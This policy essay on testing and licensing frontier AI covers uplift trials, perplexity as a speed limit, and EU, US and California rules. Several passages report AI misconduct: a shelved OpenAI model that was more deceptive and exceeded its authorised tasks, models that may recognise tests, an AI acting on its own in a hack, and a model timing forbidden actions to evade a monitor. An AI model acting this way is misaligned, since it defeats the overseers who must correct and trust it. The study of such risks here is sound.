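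### Risk compared with what

An uplift study measures marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond that of existing tools. If a terrorist could find the same instructions in a library, a chatbot that repeats them adds little risk. The internet group in the biology trial showed what people could do with existing tools. Without that comparison, the four successes in the AI group might have looked like evidence of danger.

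A model's measured effect on human capabilities depends on which tools the comparison group already has. The 2026 guidelines note that many companies' thresholds refer to increasing human capabilities without specifying whether that group has AI. Suppose each of five successive models makes success at a dangerous task 20% more likely than the model before it did. No model would look alarming next to its predecessor, but the fifth would make success about two and a half times as likely as it would be without any of them (1.2⁵ ≈ 2.5). A regulator could make this cumulative increase visible by also comparing each model with a fixed baseline, such as the internet without AI, and reporting both figures. But the fixed baseline becomes less realistic each year, and people who have never used AI become harder to find.

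Marginal risk also leaves out how many people try. If a model makes each attempt 1.4 times as likely to succeed and leads three times as many people to try, the expected number of successes rises more than fourfold. A trial that pays volunteers to do the task cannot detect the second effect.

### Perplexity as a speed limit

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a quite different yardstick, one that needs no human participants. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that AI companies should compare models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token, a word or a piece of one. Researchers usually work with the logarithm:

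log-perplexity = −(1 ÷ N) × the sum of ln p over all N tokens

Here p is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. If the model gives the right token a probability of one half every time, its log-perplexity is 0.69 and its perplexity is 2, as though it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower values are better. The German site KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) reports that OpenAI measured its models on its own internal source code, and that GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, had a log-perplexity of about 0.99.

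Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at scores of roughly 0.68 to 0.70, though he does not know which ones. He proposed that developers agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross each one until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's method of monitoring a model's written reasoning. On 30 November, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, built on the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. These limits would change over time, which Downes (2026), in a commentary of the same title, called a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

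Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the data, published Anthropic's own, and called the measure an excellent research tool, but found three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 describes these drawbacks, with figures, in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

First, perplexity covers only pretraining. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks such as writing code and gets feedback on the results. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same pretraining loss (another name for log-perplexity), but they score 127 and 142.5 on the measure of general capability that Kaplan used. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

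Kaplan's second objection is that companies could game the measure. A developer might, at almost no cost, change its training so that the loss looks worse while the model is just as strong. He also fears that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and it has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

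Other critics doubted that companies' scores could be compared at all, because models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total −ln p of 1,000, but one splits it into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,700. Their log-perplexities would be 0.77 and 0.59. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word, so a naive comparison would put its models closer to any limit than OpenAI's. Kaplan's company therefore has an interest in the outcome, although his main examples are OpenAI's own models. A simple remedy is to divide by the number of characters instead of tokens and test every model on the same text. The text would have to stay secret, or companies could train on it.

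Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a blog post, raises both of these problems but still describes the proposed measure as highly useful, and quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra calling it a natural one to track. The measure has one clear advantage over the older yardstick, the amount of computation used in training. As training becomes more efficient, the same amount of computation produces a stronger model. President Biden's 2023 order set its reporting threshold at 10²⁶ operations, but 凤凰网 reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less than that, including some that were ahead of competitors' models.

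### Judging perplexity as a surrogate endpoint

Flecainide suppressed extra heartbeats but killed patients, so medical researchers now have a fairly clear idea of what a surrogate must do. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict test. Once researchers know a patient's result on the surrogate, also knowing which treatment the patient received should not help them predict the real outcome any better. If it does, the treatment is affecting the outcome in a way that the surrogate doesn't capture.

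Perplexity fails this test as a surrogate for capability. When two models have the same loss, knowing that one had more reinforcement learning still helps predict which is more capable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o and o3, whose losses were roughly equal but whose scores were 22 points apart.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to measure how much progress perplexity fails to capture as a surrogate. He found that when perplexity stayed the same, the Epoch Capabilities Index scores of open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download, rose 52% as fast as the best open-weight scores (95% confidence interval from 35% to 75%). A limit on perplexity would then at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov warns that the result may not transfer to the leading companies' closed models, particularly if a limit made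 those companies put all their effort into the later stages of training.

A regulator cares more about a second link, from capability to harm. The biology trial gives some reason to doubt that link, because models with high benchmark scores did not give novices a clear advantage.

Still, Pachocki proposed perplexity, along with other measurements, as a signal for when to stop and check, and a signal needs less validation than proof of safety does. Firing too early only causes some delay. Failing to fire is worse, and o1 and o3 show how that could happen. Kaplan's remedy is to also track how capable the model is after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. The first of these would catch o1 and o3, but it would also bring back the problems with benchmarks that perplexity was meant to avoid.

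### Which harms have an agreed endpoint

| Outcome | What researchers can measure | Is there an agreed endpoint? |
|---|---|---|
| Missed diagnosis by a single-purpose medical program | Sensitivity and specificity against expert grading | Yes, for some diseases |
| Speed of skilled work | Time per task, in a randomised trial | Largely, though quality is harder to grade |
| Bad advice from a general chatbot | Share of answers that experts judge wrong | In part: experts must first agree on what counts as an error and how serious it is |
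| Worse mental health among users | Standard symptom questionnaires, over months | The questionnaires exist, but there is no agreed trial length or limit |
| Help with biological weapons | Novices' success at related laboratory tasks | No: surrogates only, with no agreed limit on uplift |
| Loss of human control over AI | Deception in tests, evasion of monitoring, acceleration of AI research | No |

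Uplift studies suit harms that users cause with a model's help, because researchers can give the model to some people and withhold it from others. The design works for biological weapons, but no one has decided how much uplift is too much. Neither toxicology nor statistics can determine that threshold, so regulators would have to choose it, much as the FDA's scientists chose to divide a harmless dose by 100.

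Loss of control means that AI systems act against people's wishes and people can no longer correct or stop them. If this happened on a large scale, it would affect everyone, including people who had never used the model, so there could be no control group. Researchers can measure possible warning signs, such as how often a model hides its actions from a monitor. But they cannot validate a warning sign the way the statin trial validated cholesterol, because that would require letting disasters happen and counting them, which would be unacceptable.

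Researchers might get part of the answer by studying small failures. They can let models try to evade a monitor in a closed test environment, change the training or the safeguards, and see whether evasion becomes rarer. That would be a proper experiment with a countable endpoint. It would not show whether the model behaves as well outside the test environment, where it may have something to gain.

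## 2025 and 2026: AI rules and the people who would apply them

Governments have made AI rules without waiting for agreed endpoints. By December 2026 the European Union, the White House and California had all adopted measures for powerful AI models, and Congress was considering more. None of these measures licenses general-purpose models the way the FDA licenses drugs. Most rely on tests in some way, but they differ considerably in what the tests have to show.

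### Europe postpones its high-risk rules

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024. Many of its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" uses. Examples in the European Commission's *AI Act* include sorting job applications, scoring exams and assessing people for credit. Companies that provide programs for these uses must manage the risks and make the programs suitably accurate, robust and secure.

The Act does not set an accuracy level for a program that sorts job applications, or a method for measuring whether it is biased. The EU expects technical standards to settle such questions. Once it publishes a standard in its Official Journal, a company that follows the standard gets a "presumption of conformity" (Data Protection Report, 2026), which means the authorities assume that the company has met the duty that the standard covers unless somebody shows otherwise.

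Bias testing shows why companies want a standard. Suppose 60 of 100 male applicants and 40 of 100 female applicants are qualified for a job, and a program recommends exactly those 100 people. It has made no mistakes, so it passes a test that compares error rates for men and women. But it fails a test that compares the share of each group recommended, since 60% is well above 40%. Without a standard, a company has to choose a test and hope that the authorities agree.

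The standards are late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, the Commission asked two European standards bodies for them in May 2023. The bodies missed the April 2025 deadline and a second one in August. The first finished standard came out in October 2026. It covers quality management, which is about how a company organises its work, not how accurate or biased a program is.

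So the EU moved the dates. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) took effect on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to apply. (The Parliament's researchers give 29 May as the date of adoption, but the published text carries the date 8 July.)

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
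| AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

This is the clearest case so far of a government delaying AI rules because the methods for applying them weren't ready. It is hard to tell how much of the delay came from immature science. Standards committees are slow in many fields, and the regulation also cites EU countries' lateness in setting up the authorities that would enforce the rules. The new dates are fixed, so the duties will apply in December 2027 even if the remaining standards are unfinished.

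The sixteen-month delay means more systems will be exempt from the new duties. If a company has lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same design without meeting those duties until it changes the design significantly. The American drug law of 1938 also exempted products already on sale.

### What developers of general-purpose models must test now

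The postponement does not cover general-purpose models such as GPT or Gemini. Their developers have had duties under the AI Act since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. All of them must document their models. Those whose models pose a "systemic risk" must also evaluate the models, attack them to find weaknesses, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models from theft, and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations.

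The Act requires developers to use standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art. No such standards exist, and by October 2026 the Commission had not asked anyone to write them. It instead points developers to a voluntary Code of Practice. Those that sign the code's safety chapter agree to assess four risks in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Following the code helps a company show that it complies, but the European Parliament's researchers note that only a harmonised standard brings the presumption of conformity.

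A developer must therefore assess the risk of losing control of its model, although there is no agreed way to measure that risk. As under the 1938 drug law, the company has to keep up as methods improve, and the regulator needs staff who can tell whether a method is good or merely convenient. Unlike a drug company, a developer in Europe can release a general-purpose model without anyone's approval.

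### A classified test in Washington

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Its text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a voluntary process for models that are good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software:

1. Federal agencies develop a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities and decide how high a model must score to count as a "covered frontier model".
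2. A developer can ask whether a model it is working on qualifies. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and the defence of secret government networks, decides after consulting other officials.
3. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences early.

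The order states that nothing in this part authorises a mandatory licence for AI models. A month later, White House adviser Sriram Krishnan told the Financial Times that a central agency to vet models would put "sand in the gears" of AI progress and was "never, never going to happen" under Trump, PYMNTS reported.

The benchmark only has to sort models by ability, which is the kind of task benchmarks are best at. If it wrongly puts a dangerous model below the threshold, the government loses an early look at it. This error is less serious than approving a dangerous drug, because the developer could have released the model either way.

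The 30 days also limit which tests are possible. A May draft of the order allowed up to 90 days, and some people in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm. Thirty days is long enough to run benchmarks and attack a model's safeguards. The trial of novices in a biology laboratory took eight weeks, so a similar study would have fit into 90 days but not 30.

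In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert who could catch mistakes. Liu proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to assess the evaluation standards. These centres already have secure facilities and do not depend on money from AI companies. The agencies would still make the final decision. Liu also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners, because the order contains none.

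The FDA combines the same two jobs, so the arrangement is not unusual in itself. In 1969 it published its definition of a well-controlled study on the day it rejected Upjohn's evidence for Panalba. But anyone could read that definition, and the industry challenged it in court and won a second version. By contrast, a developer that disagrees with the NSA sees only as much of the assessment as the agencies choose to share. Some secrecy is sensible, since companies that had the questions could train their models on them. But the agencies could keep the questions secret and still publish how they chose the threshold and how reliable the scores are.

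The US government has published very little about its framework for testing AI models. The White House finished the framework by its 1 August deadline but would not disclose its contents or when companies would start to use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). It was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). The NSA's deputy director said in August that the agency wanted access to "all" models but did not name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*).

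The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) raises more basic problems. A voluntary scheme doesn't cover major developers that decline to join, and the review period may be too short to find the risks. The order also came with no new money and leaves unclear who has the resources to build the benchmark.

Within weeks, events cast doubt on how voluntary the process is. When Anthropic widened access to its Fable and Mythos models in June, the government invoked export controls that barred foreign nationals from using them, even those living in the United States. Anthropic could not enforce this user by user, so it shut the models down until the government lifted the controls after private talks. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls the result "a licensing system in disguise" and complains that nobody knows what made the models too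 dangerous or what later made them safe enough.

Cato's complaint about standards seems fair, even though Cato opposes FDA-style approval of AI in any case and relies heavily on Anthropic's account of events. A company that fails to get a drug licence knows which trial was inadequate and can run a better one. Anthropic says it had tested the model with government officials beforehand and received assurances that it was safe, so by its account the test result did not decide the outcome.

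### California asks companies to explain themselves

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a framework that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, but the law does not set a test or a pass mark. When they release a new model, they must publish a summary of the risk assessment and say how far outside evaluators were involved. They must report a serious safety incident to the state's emergency office within 15 days, and must tell the authorities within 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger to life. The penalty for a violation can reach $1 million.

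The state cannot refuse a release under this law. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), describes the reasoning. Companies have most of the technical expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own safety practices, but requires them to disclose the evidence and gives public bodies the means to check it. One purpose of SB 53 is to produce evidence that lawmakers can use to write later rules.

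Of these measures, SB 53 requires the fewest assumptions about the science. Its weakness is that two companies can test for the same danger in different ways, which may make their reports impossible to compare. Ziosi and colleagues say that California will need to strengthen the system of evaluators who could check companies' claims. They also list the choice of which companies to cover among the decisions that will shape the law for years.

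That choice may already need reconsidering, because most of Anthropic's 2026 models reportedly fall below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. But SB 53 counts fine-tuning as well as initial training, so the totals under the law may be higher.

### Five federal proposals

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of a broad AI law. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would override state AI laws for three years and that one safety group said it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In July they and others introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026) describes as drawn from that draft. Its requirements would vary with the developer's size. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan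 bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists model cards (short reports on what a model can do and how the developer tested it), risk-management frameworks, independent audits, incident reports and continuing risk assessments. An auditor under such a bill can expose a problem, but the bill's summary does not mention any power to stop a release.

Another House bill, unveiled the same day in July, would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. Its sponsors were responding to a hacking incident involving an OpenAI model acting on its own, according to *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026).

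In September three senators, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, were negotiating a bill that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophes. Under the bill, the government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that the main dispute was over who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts to test and verify their models.

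The most detailed proposal to become public came from a company, Anthropic, which had been showing lawmakers a draft bill. Politico obtained the draft, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises it. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine each laboratory and its frontier models. The laboratory could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of certain kinds would have 72 hours after finishing the assessment to report it.

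Under Anthropic's draft bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. Officials would have to prove this to a court, and evaluators would not need a licence, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). Anthropic has promised to rewrite the part that overrides state laws and called its wording imprecise.

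Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today. This is plausible, since the government stopped Anthropic's own models in June without proving anything in court. (Cato, of course, would count the need for proof as an advantage.)

When tests are weak, the burden of proof largely decides the outcome. In the biology trial, AI's effect on the success rate, expressed as a ratio, had a confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. If the law required the company to prove that its model does not raise the success rate by more than half, the company would fail, because the interval extends well above 1.5. If the law instead required the government to prove that the model raises the success rate at all, the government would fail, because the interval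 extends well below 1. The same data would therefore keep the model off the market under the first law but leave it on sale under the second.

| Measure | What the tests have to do | If they cannot do it |
|---|---|---|
| US drug law since 1962, for comparison | Show that the drug is safe and works | The drug stays off the market |
| EU high-risk duties | Show that a system is accurate, robust and secure enough | The EU postpones the duties, to fixed dates |
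| EU duties for general-purpose models | Find serious risks by the best available methods | The developer defends its own choice of method |
| Executive Order 14409 | Sort models by cyber ability | The government may miss an early look at a strong model |
| SB 53 | Nothing specific; the company describes its own tests | The public learns less, and the release goes ahead |
| FRONTIER Act | Give auditors something to check | The audit says little about danger |
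| Senate negotiators' draft | Support a judgement that a model is unsafe | Undecided, as the senators have not published a text |
| Anthropic's draft | Prove an imminent risk of a catastrophe | The release goes ahead |

Another proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, would fix the tests first. It says AI has "no common measuring stick" and calls on NIST, the national laboratories and the security and health agencies to define hazard levels within six months. Each level would require its own safeguards, as the levels for nuclear sites and for laboratories that handle germs do. Federal examiners would work inside the leading companies, with full access to their models. Six months looks very optimistic, since the European bodies took more than three years to finish one standard on the comparatively easy subject of management. The agencies might be able to produce a rough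 scale in that time if they accepted that they would have to revise it often.

### OpenAI stops its own model

The closest thing to a refused licence in 2026 came from a company's own review. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as people intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks people had authorised, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

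This case had both parts of a licensing decision, a test and a veto, but OpenAI built the product, chose the tests and made the decision itself. The case is good evidence that current tests can detect some problems. The later release is harder to interpret, because OpenAI may have fixed the behaviour or the newer model may be better at recognising tests, and outsiders have little way to tell which.

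In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says it now requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and again before public release. It has also begun to use safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers in other dangerous industries write them when no single test can establish whether a system is safe.

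Suppose a company wants its staff to use a model that can run programs. In its safety case, the company might claim that the model attempts something forbidden in one task out of 10,000, and that a monitoring system catches 95% of the attempts. The system would then miss an attempt in one task out of 200,000. If the staff gave the model a million tasks a day, it would miss five attempts a day, and the company would have to argue that those five could not do serious damage.

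A reviewer has to check each step. The 95% may come from attempts that researchers staged, while a capable model might choose moments when the monitor is weakest. The two numbers would then not be independent, and more than five attempts a day could get past the monitor. Safety cases are attractive for frontier models because they do not require a validated test for every danger, but reviewers need enough skill and time to find the weak step in somebody else's argument.

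### How many people could review a model

Britain's AI Security Institute is probably the largest public team that tests frontier models. In 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff and a budget of about £66 million a year. By the end of that year it had tested more than 30 models, some before release. The companies had agreed to the testing.

The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST. Congress allowed its predecessor up to $10 million in 2024, roughly an eighth of the British budget. Agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI provided for access to major new models before and after release. According to the Congressional Research Service, these agreements did not cover all the frontier companies or require anyone to publish the results. In July 2026 NIST launched a platform that grades models in selected areas on exclusive data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils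 new AI evaluation platform*). Testing on data that developers have not seen would remove one common reason for inflated scores. But under the June order, the NSA decides which models are covered, while NIST advises.

The EU's AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025. Many of them are lawyers, economists and policy specialists, and the office also promotes AI in Europe, which means that far fewer than 125 people test models. A new EU regulation expands the office's work by putting it in charge of most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. If such a system needs an outside assessment before sale, the Commission becomes responsible for that assessment. This would be a real government check before sale, though only for a small class of products. The regulation calls for enough permanent staff with deep technical knowledge but does not give a number.

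The best-known independent evaluators, METR and Apollo Research, are smaller still, with a few dozen people each at most in 2025. METR relies mainly on donations, including about $17 million from one philanthropic programme in 2024. It does not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though they have given it free access to models. Anthropic's draft, by contrast, would allow a company to pay the evaluator that examines it.

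These organisations have probably grown since, and they already employ far more people than the dozen medical officers the FDA had in 1960. Their combined staff would still be only a fraction of the size of the FDA's drug centre in 1994, when it had nearly 1,500 people.

Evaluators' limited access to models may be a bigger constraint than a shortage of staff. A drug company must send the FDA full reports of its trials to get a licence, whereas an AI company decides which version of a model an outside evaluator sees, for how long, and whether the evaluator can read the model's reasoning or test it without safeguards. Apollo's test of Claude Opus 4.6, for example, was brief and inconclusive. *Who checks what AI can do?*, an article in *Science*, says that the most important findings about frontier AI are also the hardest to verify.

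### Training and accreditation

There is no standard route into the job. Most evaluators come from machine learning, computer security, biology or psychology, and learn to test models by working with people who already do. Short courses and fellowships also help. ARENA, a programme in London that lasts about a month, teaches programmers AI safety research skills, including how to design evaluations. The British institute gives away its testing software, Inspect, so many newcomers learn on the same tools. In Washington, the June order directed the government's personnel office to expand its hiring of cybersecurity specialists, who could help with cybersecurity tests but not with tests for biological risks or loss of control.

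No public body appears to accredit people or organisations specifically to test frontier models. Auditors can certify that a company meets ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for managing AI, but the certificate covers the company's procedures, not the safety of any particular model. Anthropic's draft would require evaluators to register, which would identify them but not test their competence.

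Europe comes closest to real accreditation, though for narrower products. Some high-risk systems need an assessment by a "notified body", usually a private testing organisation approved by a national authority. The 2026 regulation introduces codes for different kinds of AI, so that a body can assess only the kinds it has shown it is competent to assess. Of the high-risk uses the Act lists, the codes currently cover only biometric systems, such as face recognition.

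Under certain conditions, organisations that already certify products such as medical devices may assess the AI in them without the new approval for 18 months from 27 July 2026. That period ends in January 2028, about six months before the duties for AI in those products begin. By then, Europe will need enough newly approved assessors to take over.

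## Whether licensing can come before the science is mature

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that the most capable AI systems should need a licence, which a new agency could later withdraw. He wanted models to pass specific tests before release, such as a check on whether a model can copy itself, and independent experts to audit the results. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) collects this proposal and several others from the period, including a suggestion by Markus Anderljung and colleagues to require a government licence for deploying a frontier model widely, and perhaps for developing one.

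By 2026 OpenAI was asking for less. Its blueprint for a federal law, published in June, would have the government evaluate frontier models before release. But Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that the evaluator could not block a release, and that a developer could go ahead if the evaluation ran late. Anthropic moved the other way. It had backed disclosure laws in 2025, and eight days after OpenAI's blueprint it proposed that the government should be able to block dangerous releases. (The draft bill it later showed to Congress set a high bar for using that power.)

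Much of the disagreement is about whether better tests or a veto should come first. Some people want the tests first, while others think companies will not develop them until somebody has a veto. A third group would start with reporting and outside testing and add the veto later.

### The case for waiting

A licence based on a weak test can do more harm than no licence. Customers may treat a pass as proof of safety and drop their own precautions. A refusal may depend on luck or on who reviewed the file, and the company then doesn't know what to fix.

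Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, once accepted a version of this argument. He writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in 2023 and 2024, Anthropic could see that AI might one day help people make biological weapons, but did not know what form the danger would take or how best to test for it. A law written then risked imposing "pointless or low-value compliance requirements" while missing the dangers that mattered most. He therefore supported disclosure first, so that lawmakers could use the evidence to write narrower rules later.

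Khan finds the same problem in OpenAI's blueprint. Several of its duties apply to "severe risk", which it never defines, and there is no agreed way to measure loss of control or how far AI is speeding up its own development. Definitions can take years to agree on. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and Khan notes that four years later there was still no settled definition of the incidents companies must report.

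Licensing may also favour large firms. If the required tests cost $50 million, a company with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.5% of it on them, while a company with $100 million spends 50%. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), which recommends licensing, warns that high compliance costs could benefit existing large companies. Weak tests make this worse, because the small company pays just as much and the public gets little safety in return.

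The usual answer is to exempt smaller developers. The legislation Anthropic proposes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* would cover only models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and only if the developer has over $500 million in AI revenue or spends over $1 billion on research and development. An article in Lawfare notes that startups dispute whether revenue exemptions spare them the burden. Khan calls the audits and evaluations in OpenAI's blueprint a "tollbooth" that a startup reaches when it tries to join the frontier. A threshold delays these requirements until a company is larger, which helps most small companies but not the few that might challenge the leaders. Regulators may be less concerned about this than they should be. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that approval regulation may work best in an industry with few firms, because the agency can then keep track of them.

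The main weakness of waiting is that no one has proposed an error rate or a number of validated tests at which AI science would count as mature enough. Companies that don't want a licence would also have a reason to keep the tests weak. Amodei mentions the Collingridge dilemma, the idea that people often cannot foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. He now thinks the risks of AI are clear enough for binding rules. His main evidence is Claude Mythos Preview, which found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities. That is good evidence about hacking, but much weaker evidence about whether anyone can test for the other dangers his proposal covers.

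### The case for licensing first

A company that can sell a product without good tests has little reason to pay for them. The AI Now Institute cites Amy Kapczynski, an adviser to its project, who argues that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. On this view, licensing produces knowledge as well as safety, because companies must generate the evidence the regulator demands, and doctors and rival researchers can then learn from it.

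The mechanism depends on the regulator's power to refuse approval. The AI Now Institute argues that a regulator has most influence before a product goes on sale, because large technology companies can treat later fines as an ordinary expense. The maximum penalty under California's SB 53, for example, is only 0.2% of the annual revenue at which most of the law's duties begin. Carpenter and Ezell argue that the FDA can write detailed rules on how to run a drug trial largely because companies need it to accept the results. Benamouzig and Carpenter say that the need for authorisation underpins "a vast system of global experiment".

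*Safe before sale*, by Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop, applies this reasoning to general-purpose models. They interviewed 20 experts and studied how the FDA reviews its riskiest medical devices. They acknowledge that nobody fully knows the risks of these models and that risk modelling is "poor or non-existent". They still recommend an approval gate, with the burden of proof on the developer, and suggest that policymakers create exploratory tests and add more monitoring after release to catch what the gate would miss. They would also fund the regulator like those in other dangerous industries. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority had more than 1,000 staff and £140 million in revenue, about twice the later budget of the country's AI Security Institute.

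Geoffrey Hinton made the same demand on a podcast on 6 October 2026. He said that a drug company has to convince the FDA before it sells a new drug, which takes about a billion dollars' worth of work, and that AI companies should face at least that much (IT之家, *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制*, 2026). He guessed that things could get much worse within a year or two. 虎嗅网's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026) reports that Hinton got the idea at a closed briefing for senators, and describes it as shifting the responsibility for proving safety from society to the developer.

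The billion dollars is a weak point in the comparison between drug testing and AI evaluation. A drug company spends it mostly on trials whose general design it knows in advance, but an AI company could spend as much on testing for loss of control and still not know which result would count as success.

Supporters also disagree about what to license. AI Now Institute thinks the FDA's approach works best for finished applications, where someone can check whether the product does its job. For general-purpose models, it sees "potentially intractable challenges", including how to list all the possible harms beforehand, and suggests that financial regulation may be a better guide. It takes no position on whether AI needs a new agency. Stein and Dunlop want an approval gate for the general-purpose model as well, because a flaw there can spread to every product built on it. Both points seem right,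 so the general-purpose model seems to be both where a gate would be most useful and where the tests are worst.

A new agency would also have to learn from the companies it regulates. Stein and Dunlop warn about relying too much on industry, and Khan notes that under OpenAI's blueprint, the government would develop its methods together with the firms it measures. Licensing could then produce a lot of evidence that suits the applicants.

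### The case for stages

Carpenter and Ezell think the missing conditions for licensing frontier AI could develop through what they call policy learning, in which a government adopts lighter rules and revises them as it sees how they work. Officials would learn from registration and reporting how to define a regulated model, which tests are informative and how companies avoid the rules. Governments can also learn from one another, as when the United States, Japan and Canada set up AI safety institutes soon after Britain did.

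Carpenter and Ezell also give a hopeful example of competition between countries. European drug regulators long accepted cheaper trials and summaries in place of full data, but Europe moved towards the stricter American standard. In a race to the bottom, the United States would have relaxed its rules to match Europe's.

*Certified Safe* is more specific about the order. It lists three urgent tasks: improve evaluation techniques, start to specify when a model is ready for release, and better track the computing power developers use. It says four other things must be in place when licensing begins, including protection for whistleblowers and security strong enough to guard the companies' secrets.

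Its licensing process, which it borrows from aviation, also has stages. A company planning a very large training run would first need permission to train, based on a timeline, estimates of how capable the model will become, and checks on security. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for releasing that model, and the company would plan experiments to show that the model meets each one. After training, the company would run the experiments and the regulator would check them. This is a sensible way to handle immature science, since the requirements can change with every model. However, companies would find it harder to predict the requirements, and a regulator would have more room to treat two companies differently.

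Anthropic's June proposal also says policymakers could start with a lighter approach and adapt it as models advance and "the evaluation ecosystem matures". In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and limits on the overall pace of progress. Amodei presents these as parts of one law, not as successive steps, but Anthropic has begun with voluntary versions of some. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it in research to make later models more capable. Anthropic also delayed the first phase of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve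 security and alignment.

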